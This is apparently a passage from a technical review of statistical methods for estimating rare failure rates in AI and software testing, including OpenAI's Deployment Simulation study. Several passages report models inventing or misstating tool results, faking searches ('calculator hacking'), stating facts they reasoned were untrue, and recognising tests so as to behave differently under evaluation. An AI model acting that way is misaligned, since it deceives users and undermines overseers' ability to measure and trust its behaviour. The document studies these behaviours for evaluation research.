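In these examples, the evaluator chose a poor test distribution by hand. Methods that learn the distribution from test results can also miss a region. Arief, Huang and colleagues tested several of these methods on a simulated problem with two failure regions, where they could calculate the true failure rate. A version of the cross-entropy method that could learn only one bell curve concentrated its samples in one region and underestimated the rate by about 50%, even though its reported error was usually below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which moves towards failures through a series of rising thresholds, gave estimates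 30% to 40% too low. A version of the cross-entropy method with two bell curves performed well, but an evaluator would first have to know that one curve was not enough.

Weights can also go wrong within a region that produces many failures. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car that had to brake when the vehicle ahead stopped. The car crashed only if its camera system missed the other vehicle many times in a row. Plain sampling found no crashes in 10,000 runs. A simple weighted design made the camera system miss the vehicle half the time throughout the journey, and the car crashed in 77 of 100 runs.

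The simple design nevertheless gave a crash probability of only 2.6 × 10<sup>−48</sup>. A sampler that learned to cause missed detections mainly when the cars were close together gave 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, about 10<sup>33</sup> times higher, although it crashed in fewer runs. Most crashes from the simple design involved long series of needless errors that would almost never occur in real driving. Ten repetitions gave a standard error of only about 18%, so repeating the evaluation did not expose the problem. When Innes and Ramamoorthy increased the number of runs from 100 to 1,000, the simple design's estimate rose about 18,000-fold but was still far below the learned sampler's. The true probability is unknown, because measuring it by plain sampling would take too many runs.

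### Why the usual checks give no warning

A large number of failures doesn't show that the sample includes the right ones. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove that an accurate estimate needs many observed failures, but that even many may not be enough. The 5,000 failures in the bell-curve example and the 77 crashes in the braking test are both cases of this.

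A narrow confidence interval has the same weakness, because evaluators calculate it from the tests they ran. A missed region contributes nothing to the average or to the spread around it. Running more tests makes the problem harder to notice. With a million tests in the bell-curve example, evaluators still have about a 97% chance of finding no low failures, and the interval around the wrong answer becomes ten times narrower.

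Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that an evaluator who stops testing once the variance calculated from the sample falls below a chosen tolerance will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. The number of tests needed for an accurate estimate has no such limit, because it depends on how far the test distribution is from real use. The theorem shows that this check is flawed in principle, but its limit on the stopping point is too large to be useful in practice, at about 10<sup>303</sup> tests for a tolerance of 0.1. They also give a practical example in which the calculated standard deviation stays fairly small in samples of up to a million, giving a false impression of accuracy.

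Another common check is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted tests would be as informative as the weighted ones. For importance weights *w*, it is

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*².

If an evaluator applies this formula to the failing tests in the bell-curve example, the result is about 2,300, which looks healthy even though both sums omit the low failures.

Evaluators can instead apply the formula to every test, whether it passed or failed. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates this version to the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the test distribution is from real use. This version depends only on the two distributions, so it can't show whether the evaluator has missed a failure. In the bell-curve example, its theoretical value is only about 1.2 out of 10,000, which is a serious warning. But the value would be the same if the system had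 no low failures, and the estimate of 0.00135 would then be accurate to about 2%.

The effective sample size can be high even when the sample is missing something important. In a case adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, an evaluator draws 1,000 tests uniformly from a million inputs. One input accounts for half of all real use, and the others share the rest equally. The sample has a 99.9% chance of missing that one input. If it does, every sampled input has the same importance weight, one half, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum possible. If the system fails on the missing input, the evaluation has missed failures in half of all real use.

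Chatterjee and Diaconis use this case to show that a check they proposed can fail. The check measures the largest weight's expected share of the total weight, and they suggest accepting a sample when this share is below a threshold such as 1%. Here it is about 0.1%, so the sample passes. They still expect the check to work in many natural problems, and they show that it correctly detects inadequate samples in an example where the calculated standard error is misleading.

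Averaging the importance weights would expose this omission, because they should average about 1 across all tests and here they average one half. But a missing region that makes up 0.8% of use lowers the average by only 0.008, which ordinary variation between samples can hide. The check also can't detect a missing region inside a larger group. If a developer puts Welsh requests in a routine group with everything else, they have the same importance weight as the other routine requests, and the weights can average exactly 1 even if the sample contains no Welsh.

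### How many tests would be enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis also worked out how many tests importance sampling needs. For a rare failure, the answer depends on how closely the test distribution matches the failures that occur in real use. Let *p<sub>F</sub>*(*x*) be the share of real failures that occur on input *x*, and let *q*(*x*) be the chance of drawing that input as a test. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over real failures, of the logarithm of their ratio:

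*D* = Σ *p<sub>F</sub>*(*x*) ln(*p<sub>F</sub>*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).

The number of tests needed is roughly *e<sup>D</sup>* if the logarithm stays fairly close to its average. With far fewer tests, the estimate will probably be too low.

If the system in the bell-curve example had only high failures, *e<sup>D</sup>* would be about 3.5, so even a small sample would give a reasonable estimate. Adding the low failures raises *e<sup>D</sup>* to about 2.7 million. Even a sample of that size is too small, because the logarithm of the ratio is far from its average. The ratio is close to 1 for high failures and in the tens of millions for low ones.

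Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for such cases. If someone picks a failure at random from real use, its ratio *p<sub>F</sub>*/*q* must almost always be much smaller than the number of tests. In the example, 86% of real failures are low ones, and their ratio is at least 12.6 million. The evaluator therefore needs many times 12.6 million tests but has run 10,000.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also shows that when a sample is smaller than the theory requires, importance sampling will probably give a large error for some quantities.

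These requirements, like the best test distribution, depend on knowing where the system fails, as Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge. The theory explains why missing a region harms the estimate so much, but an evaluator can't use it to find out whether the weights have missed one.

Beh and colleagues also show that accurate weights matter when inputs are normally distributed and the failure region lies entirely beyond a flat boundary. If the evaluator uses the best possible bell curve, the number of tests needed stays limited however rare failures become. If the curve points in a slightly wrong direction and that error does not shrink as failures get rarer, the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows without limit. Even for the best curve, they suspect but have not proved that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough tests for both methods to work.

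### Mixing in plain random tests

A simple precaution is to draw some of the tests from real use. Corso, Kim and colleagues call this defensive importance sampling and note that it limits the worst-case variance. If 10% of tests come from the use distribution *p*, the combined test distribution *q* is at least 0.1 × *p* for every input, so no importance weight *p*/*q* can exceed 10. At worst, the estimate is about as precise as one from plain sampling with a tenth as many tests.

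This fixes the bell-curve example. Of 10,000 tests, about 1,000 now come from real use, and about eight of those are low failures. The chance of finding none is less than one in 3,000. The estimate now centres on the true rate of 0.00955, with a standard error of about 0.003, three times that of plain sampling with the same budget. But the sample now contains the evidence the evaluator needs to calculate that error correctly.

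The precaution is unlikely to catch a very rare failure. If the missed region accounts for one request in ten million, 1,000 plain tests have about a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching it. An assistant with a million requests a day would receive such a request about once every ten days. The evaluator would need 30 million plain tests for a 95% chance of including one, or 300 million tests in total if plain tests make up 10% of them.

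By the 3/*n* rule, an evaluator who runs *n* tests and draws a share α of them from real use without weighting has about a 95% chance of reaching any given region that makes up at least 3/(α*n*) of real use. With 10,000 tests and a 10% share, that threshold is 0.3%. The low failures are well above it, at 0.82% of use. The tests may miss smaller regions unless the weighted ones happen to cover them.

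The limit on importance weights can also disappear in long interactions. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that defensive sampling at each step doesn't limit the weight of a whole sequence, because the weights multiply. If each turn of a conversation can have a weight of up to 10, a 20-turn conversation can have a weight of up to 10<sup>20</sup>. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding at the start whether to draw the whole conversation from real use. If one conversation in ten is drawn from real use, no conversation can have a weight above 10.

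### Certified upper bounds

Arief, Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, Deep-PrAE, which aims for a reliable upper limit on the failure rate, even if that limit is higher than the true rate. The method treats every input as a possible failure until a passing test rules it out.

One passing test can rule out failures on many other inputs because the method assumes orthogonal monotonicity. Under this assumption, a system that fails on one input also fails on every input that is at least as extreme in all respects, so a system that passes on one input also passes on every input that is no more extreme in any respect. For example, a car that stops safely at 60 km/h on a slippery road should also stop safely at 50 km/h on a drier one.

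In the bell-curve example, suppose the system passes tests at *X* = 2.9 and *X* = −2.3. If failures are monotone on each side of zero, it must also pass everywhere between those values, so the failure rate can't be higher than the chance that *X* falls outside them, which is 1.26%. The true rate is 0.955%, so two well-placed tests give a useful upper limit. If the evaluator had tested only the high side, every value below zero would remain a possible failure, and the limit would be just over 50%, which is high enough to make the missing tests obvious.

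With many variables, the method works as follows:

1. Run a first batch of tests, chosen by any method, and record which ones pass.
2. Use each passing test to rule out failures on all less extreme inputs.
3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures, then adjust its threshold until every input it classifies as safe is one that step 2 has already ruled out.
4. Find the most likely input in each part of the remaining region and build a test distribution with one bell curve centred on each.
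5. Use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole remaining region. This step needs no further runs of the system, because the network has already defined the region.

The network mainly makes the method more efficient. Without it, the remaining region has a jagged edge, and the method needs far too many bell curves. In a driving simulation, the network reduced the number from 5,644 to 42.

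In the problem with two failure regions, the true rate always fell between Deep-PrAE's upper and lower limits, even though the first batch came from the one-curve sampler that had missed a region. In the driving simulation, the limits took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to calculate at one setting, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for plain sampling. The driving result is weaker evidence because there was no true crash rate to check the limits against. Arief, Huang and colleagues also describe the driving task as only close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

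The guarantee requires inputs that evaluators can describe as numbers with a known distribution. The main version assumes a normal distribution, but the method can extend to some others. Failures must also be monotone, and each input must always fail or always pass.

Ordinary language inputs don't appear to meet these conditions. There is no natural sense in which one request is more extreme than another in every respect, and nobody has an exact formula for how often each possible request occurs. Small changes of wording can turn a pass into a failure and back again. In the maths problems from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, failures clustered around particular values, such as the fraction 2/7, which looks more like isolated weak spots than a threshold beyond which everything fails. Because a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary, a single pass doesn't prove that even that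 prompt is safe.

In some narrower tests, failures may be closer to monotone. For example, they might become steadily more common as an evaluator increases the length of a document or the number of instructions in a prompt. The evaluator would still have to check that pattern, and the resulting limit would apply only to the variables in the test. For systems whose failures are not monotone, Arief, Huang and colleagues suggest that future work could learn a new representation of the inputs in which they are. With language, an evaluator would need evidence that this representation is correct even in untested regions, which is where the original problem arose.

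## Should tests follow real use, suspected risk or severity of harm?

The answer depends on the decision the tests need to inform. Tests that follow real use estimate how often users will encounter a failure. Tests that follow suspected risk show how a system behaves in situations that have caused trouble before. Tests that follow severity help with decisions about rare but serious harm, where the overall failure rate is of very little use. An evaluation designed for one of these purposes usually does poorly at the others.

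Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day. Some resemble past jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. A few come from people in a medical emergency. The developer judges that a failure in an emergency does 1,000 times as much harm as any other failure.

| Kind of request | Requests a day | Failure rate | Failures a day | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980,000 | 0.1% | 980 | 980 |
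| Like past jailbreaks | 19,000 | 5% | 950 | 950 |
| Medical emergency | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |

Emergencies account for about 0.5% of the failures and 84% of the harm. With 3,000 tests, a use-weighted plan gives them three. A risk-weighted plan might give nine tests in ten to the jailbreak-like requests and leave out emergencies altogether. For a severity-weighted plan, the developer can extend Neyman allocation by including the harm of a failure, *s*, so that each group's number of tests is proportional to

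*W* × *s* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)).

| Tests follow | Ordinary | Like jailbreaks | Emergency | Expected failures found | Standard error, failures a day (true value 1,940) | Standard error, harm a day (true value 11,930) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 2,940 | 57 | 3 | 6 | 790 | 57,500 |
| Suspected risk | 300 | 2,700 | 0 | 135 | 1,790 | no estimate |
| Severity | 690 | 92 | 2,218 | 27 | 1,260 | 2,500 |

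The use-weighted plan gives the best estimate of how many failures occur, but its estimate of harm is useless because it includes only three emergency tests. Even if all three pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in emergencies is 63%. If all 2,218 emergency tests in the severity-weighted plan pass, the limit is about 0.14%. The risk-weighted plan finds by far the most failures to repair but gives the worst estimate of how many occur.

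The severity-weighted plan depends heavily on the figure of 1,000, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the developer had judged an emergency failure 100 times as harmful as other failures, the same formula would give emergencies 662 tests instead of 2,218.

### The operational profile

Use-weighted testing comes from software engineering, where John Musa developed the operational profile. Musa (1999) defined it as a complete set of a system's functions with the probability that each occurs. His example was a telephone service called Fone Follower. Answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager made up 18% of its operations, unanswered ones 17% and faxes 15%. A tester with 1,000 tests would run 180, 170 and 150 on these three operations. The share of all 1,000 tests that failed would estimate the failure rate customers experience.

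Musa's method also considered severity. Laurie Williams's (2014) tutorial on it, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, teaches testers to combine the profile with information on how critical each operation is before they divide up the test cases.

Engineers have had several reasons to search directly for defects instead of following real use. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) lists three: a belief that software should be correct in every context, the lack of a precise operational profile, and the need to find rare bugs in systems that have to be very reliable. A precise profile is hard to get for a new product, because nobody yet knows how people will use it. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) warns that the best test plan for one profile may do badly under another. However, planning for a range of profiles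 can sacrifice very little reliability. In the paper's numerical example, a tester who knew the profile exactly could achieve an expected reliability of 0.481, compared with 0.477 for one who allowed for uncertainty.

A profile can also guide further testing when use changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) identifies the parts of the profile where a change would raise the risk most and assigns extra tests to them.

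Machine learning researchers were slow to adopt the idea. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) found only two recent works that explicitly considered the operational profile when testing machine learning components. Other methods considered which inputs were realistic, but they did so to find as many failures as possible rather than to assess reliability.

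### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company that already runs a popular assistant has a record of how people use it. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a way to use that record to test a model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

The team draws user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and the new model writes the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. Because the prefixes are a uniform sample of real traffic, the team can use the share of bad answers directly as a forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is in use, the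 team runs the same graders on its real answers and compares the observed rate with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the model. The other nine mostly concerned dishonest or uncooperative behaviour, such as inventing the result of a search.

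Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first was a risk-weighted test using OpenAI's existing set of Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour. This set covered only nine of the content categories. The second was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation succeeded most clearly at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, a content category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. The prompts couldn't show any change there because they recorded a failure rate of 0.0% for every model, while the real rate moved from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000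 answers.

The advantage disappears for smaller changes. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16, which means that in the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times. This matters less for a release decision, but a developer can't tell in advance which changes will be large.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were usually close to the actual rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour's true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

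### Did the forecasts beat assuming no change?

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before GPT-5.4's release. The main one was that the simulation would forecast the new model's misbehaviour more accurately than the previous model's rates would. The results did not support this hypothesis. The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66).

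The rates below, all per 100,000 answers, show how uneven the forecasts were.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

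The forecast for tool results was excellent, whereas assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly vanish, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

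The choice of score affects the overall result. The registered test used the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast for giving the observed counts a low probability. Frequent behaviours influence this score most. The gain on tool results and the loss on untrue facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining deficit.

The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This comparison favors the simulation, because assuming no change must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category in the first group. The results still show that the simulation can detect real shifts, though it also adds errors when little has changed.

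The simulation estimated rates better than the Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmed. They had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its real misbehaviour rates, and they corrected errors in both comparisons after seeing those rates. The corrections made their method look worse, which is some reassurance that they reported the result fairly.

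A forecast can be wrong because users send different messages to the new model or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from the surroundings. If the simulation had reproduced those perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that their sampling system differed from the one that serves users, and they have since replaced that sampling system.

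Tools are a harder problem, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another model imitate the tools. At first, a grading model shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model was given the original session, the code, records of past tool results and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

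### What uniform sampling left out

The sample was uniform only within the traffic that OpenAI could use. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the programming interface, the coding agent Codex, and people who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models. The main study could not detect failures that occur only in those settings, however many conversations the team replayed. Only the separate test on employees' coding sessions covered any of those settings.

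The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. This assumption may fail when a new tool appears, a product changes or world events prompt different questions. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. They conclude that the most recent traffic may be the best guide, but warn against relying on their results when a new model can do things the old one could not.

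Each test covers a single answer, so it may miss how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns. The forecasts and the later checks also use the same graders, so if a grader consistently misses some kind of deception, both figures can be too low and still agree.

The method's main gap is rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to adversarial testing and targeted work on extreme risks. Oversampling dangerous conversations and then correcting for the skew could allow it to measure rarer behaviour, but the study did not include this.

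The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one success so far, in hindsight. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this gives little indication of how well the audit would find rarer kinds.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues asked a separate instance of GPT-5.2 to judge whether GPT-5.2's conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. According to OpenAI, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For the traditional tests, which included coding benchmarks, a mathematics exam and tests for scheming, the figure was between 98.9%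 and 100%. It often recognised these tests from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

The model's written reasoning showed a similar difference. It discussed how the model was being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of those in the two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour.

This advantage probably comes from using real conversations rather than from sampling them uniformly. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations also come from real traffic and don't have the problem. A risk-weighted or severity-weighted sample of real conversations might therefore be just as hard to recognise as a test, but the comparison did not include one.

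### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Researchers outside a company can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. It was collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time.

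The average hides a large difference between ordinary chat and work with tools. In the companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents as for the rest. WildChat contains little of that work. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

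Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. This is close to comparing use-weighted with severity-weighted testing. They had GPT-5.4 judge the answers that 15 models from four companies gave to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

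One explanation is that a model's ordinary behaviour predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily, even though its scenarios target graver ones. They do not know which explanation is right. If the second is, a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release should look at how often each grave behaviour occurred, because minor failures can still dominate an average over a severity-weighted set.

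### How score weights change the result

Two evaluators with the same test results can still disagree about which model is better if they weight the results differently. Suppose the developer from the first example is considering a second model. It fails on 0.15% of ordinary requests instead of 0.1%, matches the first model on jailbreaks and fails in 0.2% of emergencies instead of 1%. The second model would produce more failures a day (2,422 compared with 1,940) but less harm (4,420 units compared with 11,930). It is therefore worse if every failure counts equally, but much better if failures are weighted by severity.

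Most benchmarks give every question the same weight, so the mix of questions can determine which model ranks first. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* with a set of 12 prompts, seven of them on mathematics, where the model that is best at mathematics wins. They also reweighted four real benchmarks, on each of which they had tested between 8 and 14 models. When they grouped questions that models tended to get right or wrong together and adjusted the weights to reflect those groups, some models moved by as many as five places in the rankings.

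Another experiment used 100,000 sets of random weights. Scores shifted by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on the fourth, a test of summarising news. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On the news test, the order of any two models almost never changed.

Much of the 10% is probably statistical noise. ANLI has 1,200 test questions. If a model gets half of them right, random weights of this kind give its score a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores would typically be 12 or 13 points apart. Two models that swap places in half of all random weightings are practically tied. The experiment is good evidence that small gaps on a benchmark mean little, but it doesn't show what would happen if the weights reflected a particular group of users.

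Results from later papers are mixed. Several of these papers report Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models change order.

- *FinTrace* (2026) ranked 13 models on financial tasks and changed how it combined nine measures. Tau stayed at 0.974 or higher, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs changed order.
- *DashArena* (2026) ranked eight models on building data dashboards. Removing any one topic moved no model by more than two places.
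- *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) found that the same four models stayed at the top under every combined score it tried, but that the order of the first three depended on the weights.
- *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) weighted benchmark items by the work activities they relate to. When it gave the activities equal weights instead of favouring the highest-ranked one, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with the original for automating work, but 0.88 for assisting workers.

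Changing the weights, then, usually preserves broad groupings of models but often changes the order of close rivals. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) similarly found that, across three benchmarks, the data often could not settle small differences in rank between agents. Huang recommends stating which mix of tasks a comparison is about and how large a difference would matter in practice before calling one agent better.

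Model rankings can change with the form of the questions as well as with the weights. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single change in form that kept the questions' meaning, such as adding typing errors, altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

### Hidden stratification

An evaluator can give extra weight only to a group that they have identified. In hidden stratification, the labels do not distinguish the failing subgroup from the rest of its class. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and less solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge, which look different and can have different consequences for the patient. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) found that the performance of systems that read medical scans differed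 by up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

A 20-point gap on a subtype that makes up 2% of cases lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. The overall rates in Deployment Simulation can likewise hide harm concentrated in a subgroup. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in about 32 of every 100,000 answers. If those answers were spread evenly across users, each user would rarely see one. If they all went to a group of vulnerable users who received 0.1% of all answers, about a third of the answers to that group would be harmful. The overall rate and its weight in the score would be the same in both cases.

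Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups. In schema completion, experts label the important subgroups in the test set and measure performance on each one. This works only for subgroups someone has thought of. In error auditing, a person examines the system's mistakes for a common feature, so the sample must already contain some of those mistakes. The third way is to have an algorithm group similar cases and check whether any group has an unusually high error rate. They found that even simple methods of this kind can help.

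Evaluations in medicine usually compare results by recorded attributes such as age or sex, but the records may not contain the attribute that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures are often associated with technical features, such as marks left by a particular hospital's equipment, and that many methods for protecting the worst-served group assume the groups are already known.

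Automatic grouping can miss the same features. It normally groups images using the system's own internal representation of them, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its task. If a slight difference between scanners causes the errors, the representation may not retain enough information to separate images by scanner.

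## Do adaptive tests find failures that nobody named in advance?

Adaptive tests often find failing inputs that nobody had thought of, but they seldom find a kind of failure that nobody had described. This is because somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, how the inputs can vary and where the search starts, and those choices limit what the test can find.

Adaptive testing uses earlier results to choose which inputs to try next. The choice can depend on distance from earlier tests, on a learned model of where failures occur, or on a score that rewards variety as well as failure.

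### Spreading the tests out

The simplest method uses only the distance between inputs. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) gives the example of a program that takes two numbers between 0 and 10 and should check whether their sum is greater than 4, but mistakenly checks whether it is greater than 3. The program fails only when the sum is above 3 and at most 4, which is a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the inputs. If the input (2.2, 2.2) passes, then (2.1, 2.1) is a poor next choice because an input so close will probably pass too.

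Their method works as follows:

1. Run one test at random.
2. Draw ten candidate inputs at random, without running them.
3. Measure the distance from each candidate to the nearest earlier test.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, and discard the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a test fails.

Spreading the tests out helps if failures come in clumps, but has little advantage if they are isolated points scattered over the whole input space. A later review with the same main title, *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009), cites several studies of numerical software in which failures did clump. In one study of control functions for nuclear reactors, virtually every fault caused failures in a single connected region.

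The 2004 experiment used 12 short numerical programs with planted errors. Each program failed on between one in 3,000 and one in 550 inputs. For every program, the spread-out tests reached the first failure in fewer runs. They needed 34% to 52% fewer runs for nine programs, 11% fewer for one and less than 2% fewer for the other two. In the best case, the average fell from 1,431 runs to 686.

Half is also the most that any method can save without information about where the failures are, according to a proof cited in the 2009 review. Suppose the failures form one block that makes up a thousandth of the inputs, and the tester knows its size and shape but not its location. The tester can lay out a grid of about 1,000 points, spaced so that one of them must fall in the block, and run them in any order. Finding a failure this way takes about 500 tests on average, compared with 1,000 for random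 testing.

### Is the spreading worth its cost?

*Adaptive random testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) objected that a count of tests leaves out the work of choosing them. Arcuri and Briand ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with planted faults and found the adaptive method highly inefficient once they included the time spent calculating distances. On a well-known triangle classification exercise, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while the adaptive method took prohibitively long. With a small, fixed number of tests, the adaptive method was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. They also argued that all the earlier evidence came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

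The cost and the failure rate are connected. To choose each new test, the method compares ten candidates with every earlier test, so the number of distances grows with the square of the number of tests. If the method always achieved the full 50% saving, the rough totals would be:

| Failure rate | Random tests | Spread-out tests | Distances calculated | Distances per test saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
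| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1.25 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1.25 trillion | 2.5 million |

At one microsecond per distance, saving one test takes 2.5 milliseconds of computation in the first row and 2.5 seconds in the second. Neither is worthwhile for a small program that runs in microseconds. The objection about computing time is much weaker for a language model, because each answer may take several seconds and may cost money to produce and grade.

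Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied on behalf of a group that had adapted the method to object-oriented programs. The group's version needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long, on average, to find the first fault. Meyer agreed that total time matters more than the number of tests. He rejected planted faults as evidence because nobody had shown that they resemble the logical errors programmers make. His group used only delivered software with real faults. His objection also applies to the 12 programs in the 2004 study, where the planted errors were swapped operators, variables and constants.

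Later results are mixed. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) reports results for eight object-oriented classes that Meyer's group tested. The adaptive method needed 21% to 94% fewer tests, but it took longer on six of the eight classes, and on one it took 11 times as long. Another study found time savings of 65% to 99% on six object-oriented programs. A third tested eight units of numerical and date-handling code and found almost no difference in seven and a 9% improvement in the eighth. Savings above 50% must come from something other than even spacing, perhaps a distance measure that happens to favour failing inputs.

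For AI systems, defining distance is the harder problem. In the 2009 review, Chen and colleagues explain that the distance between two inputs should indicate how likely they are to fail together. If it doesn't, the method is just random testing that takes more computation. For inputs that are not numbers, they suggest listing the categories that affect the system's behaviour and counting how many differ between the two inputs. For a program that recognises objects, the categories might be colour, shape and size.

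A developer could do the same for an assistant, using topic, language and length. But two medical questions of the same length would then count as identical, even if only one came from a patient with kidney disease. The developer still has to name the ways requests can differ, though not where the failures are. A numerical representation of the text would remove that requirement, but it often has hundreds of dimensions. According to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, the advantage of some versions of the method shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, and a complete solution seems unlikely.

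### Learning a map of the failures

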